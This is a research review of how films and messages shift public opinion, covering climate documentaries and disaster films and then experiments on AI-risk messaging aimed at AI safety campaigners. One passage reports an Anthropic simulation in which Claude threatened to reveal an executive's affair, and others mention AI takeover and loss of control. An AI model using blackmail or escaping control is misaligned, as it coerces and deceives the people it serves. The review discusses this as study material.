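*The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 Hollywood disaster film, is the climate film most like a thriller about AI takeover. Global warming shuts down an ocean current, a huge wave floods Manhattan, and a new ice age begins. The hero is a scientist whose warnings the American vice-president dismisses. About one in ten Americans saw the film.

For *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), Leiserowitz surveyed nationally representative samples of Americans a week before the film's release and again about three weeks after it, with extra viewers in the second survey. Among viewers, 83% were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of non-viewers. Viewers were also more supportive of climate policy and more likely to say they would change their behaviour. These differences remained after he adjusted for demographic and political factors. In a later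 essay, *The Day After Tomorrow*, he concludes without qualification that a narrative film "can have social impact at scale."

The survey does not establish that the film made viewers more concerned, because they chose to watch it. If 83% of the people who planned to see the film were already concerned, compared with 72% of everyone else, the survey would have found the same gap even if the film had no effect. Adjusting for politics removes only part of this problem, and the survey before the release could not remove the rest, because the later survey sampled different people.

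Viewers were also more likely than non-viewers to believe that global warming could shut down the Gulf Stream or cause a new ice age, the film's two main premises. This is harder to explain by a general worry about the climate, which would not usually include an ice age. Leiserowitz's grant record in the Grantome database shows that he had predicted a similar shift, from expecting gradual warming to expecting sudden catastrophe. The film probably did teach people something, although climate scientists thought a new ice age very unlikely.

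Even if the film caused the whole gap of 11 percentage points, it would have raised concern nationally by only about one point, because nine in ten Americans did not see it. Leiserowitz planned a third survey four months after the release, but his essay gives no separate results from it.

In Germany, the film made viewers less certain that the climate was changing. *Double Impact* (Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz, 2004) surveyed 1,118 cinemagoers in six cities just before and just after they watched it. The share who thought global climate change "very probable" fell from 41.8% to 25.7%. Most of those who changed their minds moved only to "rather probable", and the share who thought it improbable rose from about 9% to 11%.

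Reusswig and colleagues had expected belief in climate change to rise, but it fell. They suggest that German viewers expected slow warming, saw New York freeze instead, and thought that if this was climate change, it might not happen. The study had no control group, but the fall is unlikely to be a demand effect, because participants who guessed what climate researchers hoped to hear would have reported more belief.

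The film did not make these Germans fatalistic. About 82% thought its main message was to save the climate to avoid a disaster, and only about 10% took the message to be that nothing could be done. Reusswig and colleagues also report that the film made people more willing to act or to demand political action. People can become less sure that a danger is real and still want more protection from it, perhaps because they have now pictured it.

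The disaster film reached people who were not already worried about the climate. Lowe, Brown and colleagues surveyed British filmgoers for *Does tomorrow ever come?* (2006) and found that only 5% had come because they were interested in climate change or environmental films. In another British study, Balmford and colleagues asked viewers to divide £1,000 among five good causes, and before the film, climate change received the least.

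### From concern to action

*An Inconvenient Truth* (2006) is a documentary in which former vice-president Al Gore lectures on climate change. It is closer to an argument than a story, so its effects are better evidence of what films can do than of what narratives can do. It earned about $20 million in American cinemas in June and July, and it ends with a call for viewers to act.

Nolan (2010), in *"An Inconvenient Truth" Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases*, studied a sample of cinemagoers and a sample of students. Watching the film increased viewers' knowledge, their concern and their willingness to reduce greenhouse gases. But when Nolan contacted the students a month later, those who had been willing to act had not necessarily done so. Beattie, Sale and McGuire (2011), in *An inconvenient truth?*, ran an experiment using clips from the film. According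 to The Conversation's *Ten years on how Al Gore's An Inconvenient Truth made its mark*, participants felt more empowered and more motivated to change how they lived.

People's purchases are better evidence of a film's effect than their stated views. *The Al Gore Effect* (Jacobsen, 2011) examined purchases of carbon offsets, which are payments towards projects such as wind farms or new forests that make up for the buyer's own emissions. It used a list of the 1,389 American zip codes where cinemas had shown *An Inconvenient Truth*, and records of 12,902 purchases from one charity, Carbonfund, between March 2006 and March 2008. It compared purchases in zip codes within ten miles of a showing with purchases in those further away.

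In the two months after the film opened, offset purchases in the nearby zip codes rose by about 50% relative to the others. The effect seemed largest within five miles of a cinema. It weakened in the third and fourth months and was close to zero by the fifth. Purchases near cinemas did not fall below their usual level afterward, so people had bought extra offsets rather than just making planned purchases earlier.

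Economists used the same method for *16 and Pregnant*, and it again depends on the two groups of places following parallel trends. It is more convincing here because the gap opened in the month of the release and closed as the film left cinemas, and any other cause would have needed the same timing. However, the data include only three months before the release. Jacobsen's figures also imply that people in the more distant zip codes bought only about 50 offsets in the two months after the release, so the true effect could be well above or below 50%.

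Most offsets lasted a year, so Jacobsen could check whether buyers renewed them. He found no sign in June and July 2007 that they had. Carbonfund did not remind buyers when their year was up, and a reminder might have helped. But if the buyers had still been as concerned as when they left the cinema, some would presumably have renewed without one.

The total effect was tiny. Jacobsen estimates that the film led to 182 extra purchases from Carbonfund, worth about $16,000. If other sellers had the same increase, the emissions saved would equal a year's emissions from about 5,500 of the more than 100 million American households. He says the film could have made a noticeable difference only if these purchases reflected a wider change in opinion.

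Polls offer some evidence of a wider change in opinion, but it is hard to credit to the film. Jacobsen cites Pew Research Center polls showing that the share of Americans who blamed human activity for global warming rose from 41% in June 2006 to 50% in July. At about $6.50 a ticket, the film had sold roughly three million tickets by the end of July, enough for about 1% of the population. Even if it had changed every viewer's mind, it could directly account for only about one of the nine points. The rest would have to come from publicity, other news or chance. Gallup asked a similar question after the release and found that 61% blamed human activity, almost the same share as in 2003. National averages can also hide movement in opposite directions, and Democrats and Republicans grew further apart on climate change in the years that followed.

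### Fifteen months after *The Age of Stupid*

Researchers have followed viewers of *The Age of Stupid*, a 2009 British film, for longer than those of any other climate film. In it, an old man living alone in 2055, after climate change has devastated the world, watches documentary footage from 2008 and asks why people didn't save themselves. Its makers wanted to turn 250 million viewers into climate activists.

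*Lights, camera … action?* (Howell, 2011) reports surveys of 241 people at a cinema in Edinburgh before and after they watched the climate change film *The Age of Stupid*, and of 162 of them again 10 to 14 weeks later. *Investigating the long-term impacts of climate change communications* (Howell, 2014) reports a final survey of 104 of the participants about 15 months after the film.

After the film, 94% of viewers believed they could do something to stop climate change getting worse, up from 86% before it, and more felt motivated to try. When Howell surveyed them again 10 to 14 weeks later, both belief and motivation had returned to roughly their original levels, and they stayed there. About one viewer in nine left the cinema less convinced that there was any point in cutting their own emissions.

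This audience had little room to change. Before the film, 82% were already "very concerned" about climate change, and 62% had given money in the past year to a group that campaigned on it. The film might have had a larger effect on the general public, but they did not come to see it. The study also had no comparison group. Howell acknowledges that if concern would otherwise have fallen over those 15 months, the film may have helped to keep it steady.

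The answers about flying show that a promise made after a film may mean little. Ten weeks or more after seeing the film, 20 people in the final sample said that because of it they would take their holidays that year without flying. Nine of them flew anyway, when Howell would have expected ten to fly if the promises had made no difference. People who had other reasons for not flying were much more likely to keep to their plans.

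About 12% of viewers said the film had led them to send a message to a politician, but this figure may be unreliable because people seem to be poor judges of why they act. In the final survey, many viewers credited the film with habits they had earlier attributed to other reasons. A campaign that asks viewers whether its film made them act will probably overestimate the film's effect.

### *Gasland*: from a screening to a local law

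None of these studies traced a film's influence as far as a law. In *No Fracking Way!*, Vasi, Walker and colleagues (2015) tried to do so for *Gasland*, a 2010 documentary about fracking, which extracts gas by pumping water, sand and chemicals into rock at high pressure. In the film's most famous scenes, people living near gas wells set fire to their tap water, which apparently contains methane.

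In the path they propose, the film gets people searching for information about fracking and discussing it online, and newspapers cover it more. Activists then find it easier to argue for a ban because the public has started to see fracking as a problem. They show the film in their own towns, some of the audience join protests, and the protests put pressure on local officials.

Even when many people are privately angry about pollution, they often put up with it without complaining together. A screening can help because they see that their neighbours share the grievance, and the organisers can ask them to act. Vasi and colleagues describe an earlier example from Wisconsin, where activists showed *From the Ground Up*, a 1992 documentary about mining, in bars and churches and at county fairs. They stress that films and books do not mobilise people without intensive organising.

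To separate the film's effect from coincidence, Vasi and colleagues looked at when and where changes occurred. Any national effect of *Gasland* should have been strongest when the television network HBO broadcast the film and when it was nominated for an Academy Award. Any local effect should have been strongest in towns that screened it, soon after the screening. The spread of drilling would also have increased public interest, but there is no reason it should have done so in the week of a broadcast.

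Vasi and colleagues found that the film contributed to more internet searches, social media discussion and news coverage. They also found that in the states above the Marcellus Shale, a gas-rich rock formation in the eastern United States, local screenings contributed to protests against fracking, which in turn contributed to temporary local bans.

The national result is more convincing than the local one, because HBO is unlikely to have scheduled the film around what people were searching for that week, whereas activists chose where to hold the local screenings. For example, residents of a small Pennsylvania town might form a group after a company leases land nearby, screen *Gasland* in March, protest in April, and win a moratorium in June. A group that active might have protested without the film. Researchers can compare towns with similar amounts of drilling, but they can't easily measure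 how angry or well organised the residents were before the screening.

Josh Fox, the director, told the researchers that there were dozens of examples of the film's impact in specific places. He may be right, but he is not a neutral source. A campaign could get better evidence at little cost. If 40 towns asked for a screening and it had time for only 20, it could choose the 20 by lottery and count the protests and votes in both groups a year later.

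### Dystopian fiction and radical action

Dystopian fiction may also affect which kinds of political action people find acceptable. Calvert Jones and Celia Paris tested this in three experiments, reported in *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018). Participants who read and watched excerpts from *The Hunger Games* or *Divergent*, in which young people rebel against an oppressive government, became more willing to say that radical political action, especially violent action, could be justified.

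On-screen violence alone does not seem to have caused this effect, since action scenes from the *Fast and Furious* films did not produce it. Jones and Paris also found no sign that dystopian stories made people trust the government less or feel more powerless, although critics of the genre often expect both.

Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of cause and effect than any of the cinema surveys. But participants did not choose what they watched, and saying that violence could be justified is very different from taking part in it. The result probably depends on the plot too. In *The Hunger Games*, a heroine fights to overthrow a villain, whereas *The Day After Tomorrow* ends with a politician apologising. A film in which heroes stop an AI company by force might be more like *The Hunger Games*.

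### A danger that nobody has experienced

The table compares these cases. "None shown" means the study did not link the film to a policy, though the film may still have had influence.

| Film | What seems to have changed | How long it lasted | Link to policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Day After Tomorrow*, US | Concern, policy support, intentions | At least three weeks | None shown |
| *The Day After Tomorrow*, Germany | Less certainty about climate change, more willingness to act | Measured straight after the film | None shown |
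| *An Inconvenient Truth* | Knowledge, concern, purchases of carbon offsets | Two to four months for purchases | None shown |
| *The Age of Stupid* | Motivation, belief that one can help | Gone within 10 to 14 weeks | Some viewers said they wrote to politicians |
| *Gasland* | Public discussion, local protest | Probably short, except for the laws | Local moratoria, through protest |
| *The Hunger Games* and *Divergent* | Willingness to justify radical action | Unknown | None shown |

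Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people find it hard to engage with dangers that have no connection to their own lives, such as an AI takeover. They think nuclear war was different in 1983, because everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many people remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. *Gasland* fits this argument, because every viewer had a kitchen tap and some lived near a gas well.

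*The Day After Tomorrow* fits it less well. No living person had seen an ice age begin, yet American viewers seem to have become more willing to believe that one could, so lack of experience evidently doesn't stop people learning from a film. But the German viewers' reaction shows the risk of choosing the most spectacular version of a danger. They already believed in climate change, and a version that looked nothing like what they expected made them less sure of it. Someone who thinks AI might slowly escape human control could react the same way to a film in which robots conquer the world within days.

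It would be harder for a film about AI to lead to a law the way *Gasland* did. *Gasland*'s viewers could go to a meeting of their own town council and ask for a moratorium on drilling nearby. The closest equivalent for AI is a data centre. A town can refuse to have one, but the company can build somewhere else, and residents may object to the noise and the electricity bills without believing that AI could take over. The rules that matter most for preventing a takeover are national or international, and a local screening doesn't give its audience direct access to the people who write them.

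Timing is easier to control. Leiserowitz and Philip Solomon Hart tracked visits to six websites about global warming around the release of *The Day After Tomorrow*. Traffic was unusually high from ten days before the release until 19 days after it, and organisations that waited until opening day to launch their pages missed the first week. AI safety campaigners should expect a similarly short period of attention. It could still be long enough if a vote falls within it, because a law stays in force after the audience stops thinking about the film.

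## What happens in experiments when people meet warnings and stories about AI?

In experiments about AI, people usually rate its dangers higher straight after reading or hearing about them. Most of these experiments used headlines, articles or a talk, and only a few used anything like a story. They are therefore better evidence about the effects of warnings and arguments than about the films and dramas that some advocates want to fund.

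### Headlines and the distraction hypothesis

Critics often complain that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography. Some add that this suits technology companies, which would rather discuss a speculative future than their current products. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the first complaint, which they call the distraction hypothesis, in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people. All were from the United States except 1,500 British participants in the second experiment.

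Each participant in the main groups read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a catastrophic risk, another about its immediate harms and a third about its benefits, while a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ only in topic. They call the headlines "narratives", but the headlines have no developed characters or plot and are closer to bare warnings.

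The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed people's answers compared with seeing no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual threshold about three would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. The last column shows which results remained significant after correcting for this.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Clear after correction? |
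|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Borderline |
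| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

Reading five headlines made people see AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, but the size of the effect depends on the question. In the third study, the rise relative to the length of each scale was only about half as large on the ten-point scale as on the five-point scale.

In the capability question, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each harm, which mixes two beliefs. Someone can think AI could wipe out humanity and still feel sure it won't. They noticed this problem after the first study and added separate questions about likelihood and impact, but their clearest result on existential risk still comes from the capability question.

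The studies found little sign that warnings about extinction crowd out other worries. Most ratings of immediate harms rose slightly or stayed the same. In the second study, though, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. Misinformation may seem less serious to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. The third study was larger and found no such fall. Its margin of error runs from about −0.2 to 0.4, which rules out a drop as big as the earlier one, at least among Americans.

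This is good evidence against one version of the distraction hypothesis, in which people who worry more about extinction worry less about other harms. But critics also argue that institutions can be distracted. If a Senate committee has time for only one hearing on AI this year and holds it on extinction, it will not hold one on biased hiring software, even if every senator is equally worried about both. An experiment that lets people rate each harm separately cannot detect that kind of distraction, because participants do not have to choose between harms.

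In every group, including the one that had just read about catastrophe, people also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, which is an obstacle for a campaign about extinction. They rated the impact of the two as roughly equal, which is odd if they took extinction literally. Many of them may not have pictured it. A story might help them do so, but an experiment that uses only headlines can't show whether it would.

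A one-sentence warning seems to have even less effect than five headlines. In 2021 Bingaman and colleagues reported that 58% of people who read no message supported the development of AI, compared with 55% of those who read that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity".

### Articles about catastrophe

Longer texts have produced larger changes. In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, the 97 people given the "Doomsday" packet read seven or eight pages of excerpts and had to pass a reading test. The excerpts came from an overview of catastrophic risks by the Center for AI Safety, a *New York Times* article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn about AI, and a report by the AI company Anthropic on simulations in which AI models turned against their employers. In one simulation, Anthropic's model Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair. The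 packet had a few characters and a blackmail plot, but most of it was argument.

Hou and colleagues did not compare these readers with the 718 people who read neutral explainers, but they published both groups' averages, so subtracting one from the other gives the difference. They used five-point scales for all three topics.

| Topic | Change among catastrophe readers | Average change among neutral readers | Difference |
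|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in safety testing | −0.32 | +0.18 | −0.50 |
| How positive AI's effect on society is | −0.40 | +0.10 | −0.50 |
| Worry about losing control of AI | −0.14 | −0.55 | +0.41 |

The fall in confidence in safety testing now looks more secure, because the neutral readers answered the same questions and their confidence rose.

Hou and colleagues found the result for loss of control inconclusive, because agreement among people who read about catastrophe fell only slightly, from 3.21 to 3.07. But the second survey used different, much more extreme statements on this topic. Before reading, people considered claims such as "Humans may become overly reliant on AI systems for important decisions". Afterwards, they considered whether humans "may no longer be able to turn [AI systems] off". Agreement fell in every group, but least among people who had read about catastrophe,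 so the articles probably did make them more worried about losing control.

It is unclear how much more worried they were. The difference was about 0.6 points compared with people who read explainers about recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films on Netflix, but only about 0.2 compared with people who read about large language models. One of the language-model explainers said that nobody fully understands how these models work, which may itself have worried readers. Hou and colleagues did not test any of these differences statistically, and the group of 97 people was small.

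The people who read about catastrophe did not change their expectations about AI replacing human workers. This is some evidence that they weren't just giving the gloomy answers they thought the researchers wanted, since they would probably have given gloomier answers about jobs too.

The experiment mainly tested whether it matters if writers describe AI in human terms. Half of the neutral readers saw phrases such as "how they think and make the decisions they do", and the other half saw less human versions, such as "the mechanisms behind them". The evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. Campaigners therefore have little reason to think that an explainer will be more alarming if it says that AI "wants" or "decides" things. The result doesn't extend to a drama like *Handover*, in which the AI system deceives people and drives the plot, because changing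 a few verbs in an explainer is a much smaller intervention.

Hou and colleagues chose risk-focused articles partly because an earlier American experiment had found that such material could change opinions. That experiment, conducted in May 2024, is one of the few to measure support for a policy. Some participants read a mock news article of about 400 words on the risks of AI, such as medical errors, surveillance and lost jobs. Others read a similar article about its benefits, and a control group read only a short definition of AI.

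On seven-point scales, the article about risks lowered people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.80 points and their support for developing it further by 0.67, but raised the importance they gave to federal regulation by only 0.21. The article about benefits did not reduce support for regulation. People can evidently become much more negative about a technology without becoming much keener on regulating it, perhaps because many already wanted regulation or doubted that the government would do it well. A campaign that measured only attitudes to AI would have greatly overestimated its effect on views about regulation.

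The experiment has two weaknesses. The researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on either article, but the control group had no article to read. That group ended up with 1,330 people and the risk group with 877. If impatient people have different opinions about AI, the groups were no longer fully comparable. The risk article also covered familiar harms more than extinction, so the results may apply better to a campaign about jobs and surveillance than to one about AI takeover.

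### A talk, some videos and no control group

The audience at the Harvard talk on AI extinction heard both sides to some extent. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, and then Kestin spent 35 minutes drawing out his arguments and raising objections, such as that AI models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The average estimate of the risk still rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who completed both surveys, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

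Kestin and Soares found that the rise came mostly from people who had heard little about the subject. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
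| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers probably moved most because they were hearing the arguments for the first time. All the groups started with similar estimates, so the newcomers did not simply have more room to rise. The fall among experts means little because it comes from only two people, both self-described experts.

Part of the pattern may arise because Kestin and Soares asked about earlier familiarity only after the event. Someone whom the talk had impressed might decide that they had known only "a little" beforehand, while someone who was unmoved might decide that they had heard it all before. Reported low familiarity would then be linked to large changes even if actual familiarity was not. Asking the question before the talk would have avoided this problem.

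The study had a self-selected audience and no control group. Both authors also took part in the event, and Soares was promoting his own book, which gave him an interest in showing that the talk worked. But the survey used the same questions both times, and he and his co-author published the result for experts even though it didn't help their case. The study is reasonable evidence that an hour of argument can change some interested people's views for at least a few minutes.

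In 2023 Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to reduce existential risks, showed news articles and videos about AI to 500 American and Dutch adults in ten surveys of 50 people each. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% beforehand to 20.3% afterwards.

The rise is about as large as the one at Harvard, from a much lower starting point, and videos produced larger rises than articles. But the average doesn't show how the rise was spread across people. Everyone might have gone up by about seven points, or one person in ten might have gone up by nearly 70 while the rest stayed where they were. A campaign would want to know whether its material affects most people or only a few.

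Georgiadis also reported that awareness rose among 26% to 64% of participants, depending on the article or video. This figure counts people who ranked AI higher than before as a possible cause of extinction, or named it for the first time, but does not subtract those who ranked it lower. Suppose a video changes nobody's opinion, but people answer a little carelessly, so that 20% rank AI higher the second time and 20% rank it lower. The video would still be recorded as having a 20% success rate. The change in the average estimate avoids this flaw because rises and falls cancel out.

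These surveys had no control group either, and participants could easily guess how their answers were meant to change. A follow-up, the Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News*, tested more articles and videos and added a question asking people to rate their concern from 0 to 10, but it again compared participants' answers with their own earlier ones.

The pilot described in *Effective AI Outreach* provides even weaker evidence. In it, 79% of respondents reported greater concern about catastrophic risks after about three minutes with educational material. That figure relies on people's own reports of how they changed. Viewers of *The Age of Stupid* were poor judges of the film's influence on them, and it is easy for a respondent to say "more concerned" to somebody who has just shown them a warning.

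### The few tests of stories

Severin Field, a researcher on a Cambridge AI safety fellowship, came closest to testing a story about advanced AI against an argument. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and gave each person one of four texts at random.

The text most like a story was an excerpt from *Situational Awareness*, an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Field chose the excerpt for its vivid, emotional scenario of the near future. The other texts were an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older warning by the technologist Bill Joy that focuses on other technologies, and a *WIRED* article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Before and after reading, participants rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off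 our AIs if they behave badly".

Concern rose very slightly overall, but Field found no significant effect of any text. Even the scenario and the *WIRED* article produced similar responses. Participants rated Russell's argument the most plausible and convincing.

This is weak evidence, because only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text. With groups that small, an experiment can reliably detect only a difference of well over half a standard deviation, several times the usual advantage of stories over other messages. The scenario's true effect could be zero or as large as the average effect of a film.

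The participants' comments are more informative. Slater and Rouner's theory predicts that a story will make people less inclined to object, but these readers objected freely. One complained that there was "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another criticized extrapolating from past improvements in computing, so the excerpt evidently contained a forecast as well as a scenario. People who build AI systems can find flaws in a story about AI more easily than most viewers of *Handover* could.

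The best comparison of stories with information is a field experiment that measured real behaviour. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). Each legislator received one of six messages, chosen at random, with an invitation to a webinar about AI.

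Some messages contained a narrative, such as the case of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Others offered expert information and a fact sheet. The control message gave only basic details about the think tank and a link to its website. Schiff and Schiff then recorded who clicked the links and who registered for or attended the webinar.

Narratives raised legislators' engagement by 30% compared with the control message, and expert information did just as well. The increase is relative, so if 10 in 100 legislators had responded to the control message, about 13 would have responded to a narrative. Legislators in states that had not yet passed any laws on AI were more likely to respond, whichever message they received.

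This experiment has many features that others lack: random assignment, a fair alternative to the story, an audience with real power, and an outcome that participants did not know was being measured. But a click shows interest, not agreement. A legislator who opposes all AI regulation might open a story about a wrongful arrest to see what the other side is saying, or a staff member may have clicked instead. One of the "narratives" was about competition between the United States and China, which is more of a theme than a story. None of the messages had to persuade anyone that AI could cause extinction. The result supports using stories to get a meeting with a legislator, but it gives no reason to think they work better than a good fact sheet.

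### Killer robots on film

In a study described for Good Authority, political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young investigated how decades of science fiction about murderous machines have affected public opinion. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans for their views on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. They also asked which of a list of popular films and series people had seen, including several with killer robots. Half of the participants answered the film questions first, so that the films would be on their minds when they gave their opinions about the weapons.

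Reminding people of the films had no significant effect overall, and neither did calling the weapons "killer robots", as campaigners for a ban do. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons than other people were, and the reminder strengthened their opposition.

Carpenter and Young conclude that fiction about killer robots has no measurable effect on most people, but their experiment can't show that because nobody watched a film during it. Reminding people of *The Terminator* is a much weaker treatment than having them watch it, and if the film had already convinced most Americans, a reminder might change nothing. The experiment does suggest that campaigners gain little from mentioning famous films or using a frightening name.

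The pattern among science-fiction fans is also hard to interpret, because they chose to watch those films and something other than the films might explain their opinions. Other surveys have found that people who watch more science fiction are more supportive of new technologies, including AI. Fans may find a technology exciting because they have seen it on screen, even when the plot presents it as a threat. Somebody who wants to fund a thriller about AI takeover has good reason to test this possibility before the film's release, by showing it to a random half of a test audience and then asking everyone whether they want companies to build more powerful AI.

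### What nobody has tested

The table sorts the main experiments by what people read, heard or remembered. None of them measured the same people's opinions again weeks later.

| Material | Kind | Comparison | Policy views or behaviour measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines about catastrophe | Bare warning | No headlines | Petitions and AI policies, in some studies |
| The label "killer robots" | Bare warning | A neutral name | Opposition to autonomous weapons |
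| Mock article on AI's risks | Argument | A definition of AI | Importance of regulation |
| Packet of articles on catastrophe | Mostly argument | The readers' own earlier answers | None |
| Harvard talk and discussion | Argument | The audience's own earlier answers | Whether the risk should be a global priority |
| News articles and videos | Mostly argument | The viewers' own earlier answers | Government regulation and military involvement |
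| Scenario sent to AI experts | Part story, part forecast | Two other texts on risk and a news article | None |
| Emails to state legislators | Stories and themes | Expert information, or basic details | Clicks and webinar attendance |
| Reminder of science-fiction films | Memory of stories | No reminder | Opposition to autonomous weapons |

Only the experiments on experts and legislators compared something like a story with an argument. The experiment on experts was too small to detect a realistic difference, and the one on legislators was about current uses of AI. No experiment in the table assigned members of the public to watch a drama about AI takeover. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants whether they would support or sign a petition for responsible AI, but their article focuses on how people rated AI's risks and benefits.

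The lack of follow-up matters because the effects of other stories usually shrink. If the people in the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys lost half of their increase within two months, their average estimate of the danger would have been about 17%, compared with 13.5% at the start. They may have lost the whole increase. Without follow-up, nobody knows whether people who hear about AI risk in the news every week keep their higher estimates or become bored with the subject.

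*The As-If Machine* (2026) used a better design to test stories about other unfamiliar dangers, in two preregistered studies with 1,007 and 894 participants. Some participants worked with an AI system to write a story about their own lives in a future shaped by a particular policy choice, on either science funding or satellite cybersecurity. One comparison group read a short expert account of the same subject, and another used the system to write about something unrelated. The second comparison group is useful because writing with an AI system might affect people's mood whatever the subject.

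The stories made the distant scenarios feel closer, but their effect on policy attitudes varied widely by subject, even though the same researchers used the same method. For satellites, the effect was 0.54 standard deviations compared with the expert's account and 0.67 compared with unrelated writing. For science funding, the figures were 0.16 and 0.10, and the 0.10 could be due to chance. One experiment on one film about AI would therefore not settle whether stories about AI change policy attitudes.

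These figures also imply that reading the expert's account did little by itself. Compared with unrelated writing, its effect was about 0.13 for satellites and −0.06 for science funding. A film is more like that account than like the personal stories, since all viewers see the same story and none of them are in it. But losing satellites, like an AI disaster, is a danger most people have never experienced, and the results show that people can change their minds about a policy after imagining such a danger in detail.

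A decisive experiment on AI would have three groups. One would watch an episode of a drama such as *Handover*, another an explainer making the same claims, and the third something unrelated. On the same day and again two months later, researchers would ask everyone about AI, including where they rank it among other problems and whether they support a specific law. They could also offer each person a simple way to write to a legislator, and count the letters.

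To have an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.12 standard deviations for the drama over the explainer, the researchers would need about 1,100 people in each of the three groups at the end, or 3,300 in total. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 4,800 for their third study. A study of that size could lose nearly a third of its participants before the second survey and still be large enough. A suitable drama should not be hard to find, since YouTube channels such as Species already publish stories about AI takeover. A funder planning to pay for more of these stories could fund this experiment first.

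## Which stories about AI persuade people most?

Advocates who want the public to take AI seriously disagree about which danger to present first. Some lead with extinction, as Soares does in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Others would start with harms people already see, such as lost jobs, chatbots that hurt children, or the water and electricity data centres use. Many of this second group are just as worried about extinction. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that warns the public about extinction risk, says in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that it is his main concern, but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination".

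Trippenbach and colleagues, who favour starting with present harms, give three reasons why warnings about extinction fail to persuade people. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, they have no personal experience of an AI takeover, and they underestimate exponential growth. Suppose an AI system's abilities double every month. After a year they will be 4,096 times as great, but someone who expects every month to add as much as the first would guess 13 times. That person may find it absurd that AI could outgrow human control within months. These reasons are plausible, but Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of the three affects how people respond to warnings about AI.

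FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) also recommends concrete examples of harm to real communities. It advises communicators to emphasise the people who design and run AI systems, so that the public can see AI as something people control and policy can change. Takeover stories usually present AI as something people can't control, because the machine acts on its own.

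### Choosing the best and worst message

In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling, a method called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff.

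Suppose Ruth sees four invented messages: AI could take your job, a chatbot could harm your child, terrorists could use AI to build a weapon, and AI could end the human race. She picks the one about her child as the most compelling and the one about the human race as the least. Those two choices show which message she finds more compelling in five of the six possible pairs. They don't show how she ranks the job message against the weapon message.

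The simplest way to score a message is to take the number of times people picked it as best, subtract the number of times they picked it as worst, and divide the result by the number of times it appeared. In the real survey, each message appeared about 3,500 times. If people picked the message about children as best 1,400 times and as worst 500 times, it would score about 0.26.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average and those about children also did well, while those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, although 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth out of six. The three messages about children did about equally well, which suggests that the subject mattered more than the wording. The weakest message on mental health was the one most like a story, in which somebody describes an AI therapist that "made me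 doubt what's even real anymore". It was only one sentence long, so its low score is only weak evidence against storytelling.

Trippenbach and colleagues only rank messages against each other, so their study cannot support their conclusion that existential risk is "not an effective theme" for engaging the public. Each question makes respondents pick the most and least compelling of four messages, even if all four would persuade them to contact their senator, or none would. Because every question produces one best and one worst, the scores add up to zero however persuasive the whole set is.

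The survey also didn't measure whether any message changed what people believed. Respondents may pick the message about jobs because they already agree with it. In an earlier survey by the Seismic Foundation, 57% of people in five countries were already concerned about AI's effect on jobs, which leaves fewer people for such a message to convince. A warning about extinction might seem less compelling but change more minds. Such warnings can change some minds, as the catastrophe packet did in the experiment by Hou and colleagues.

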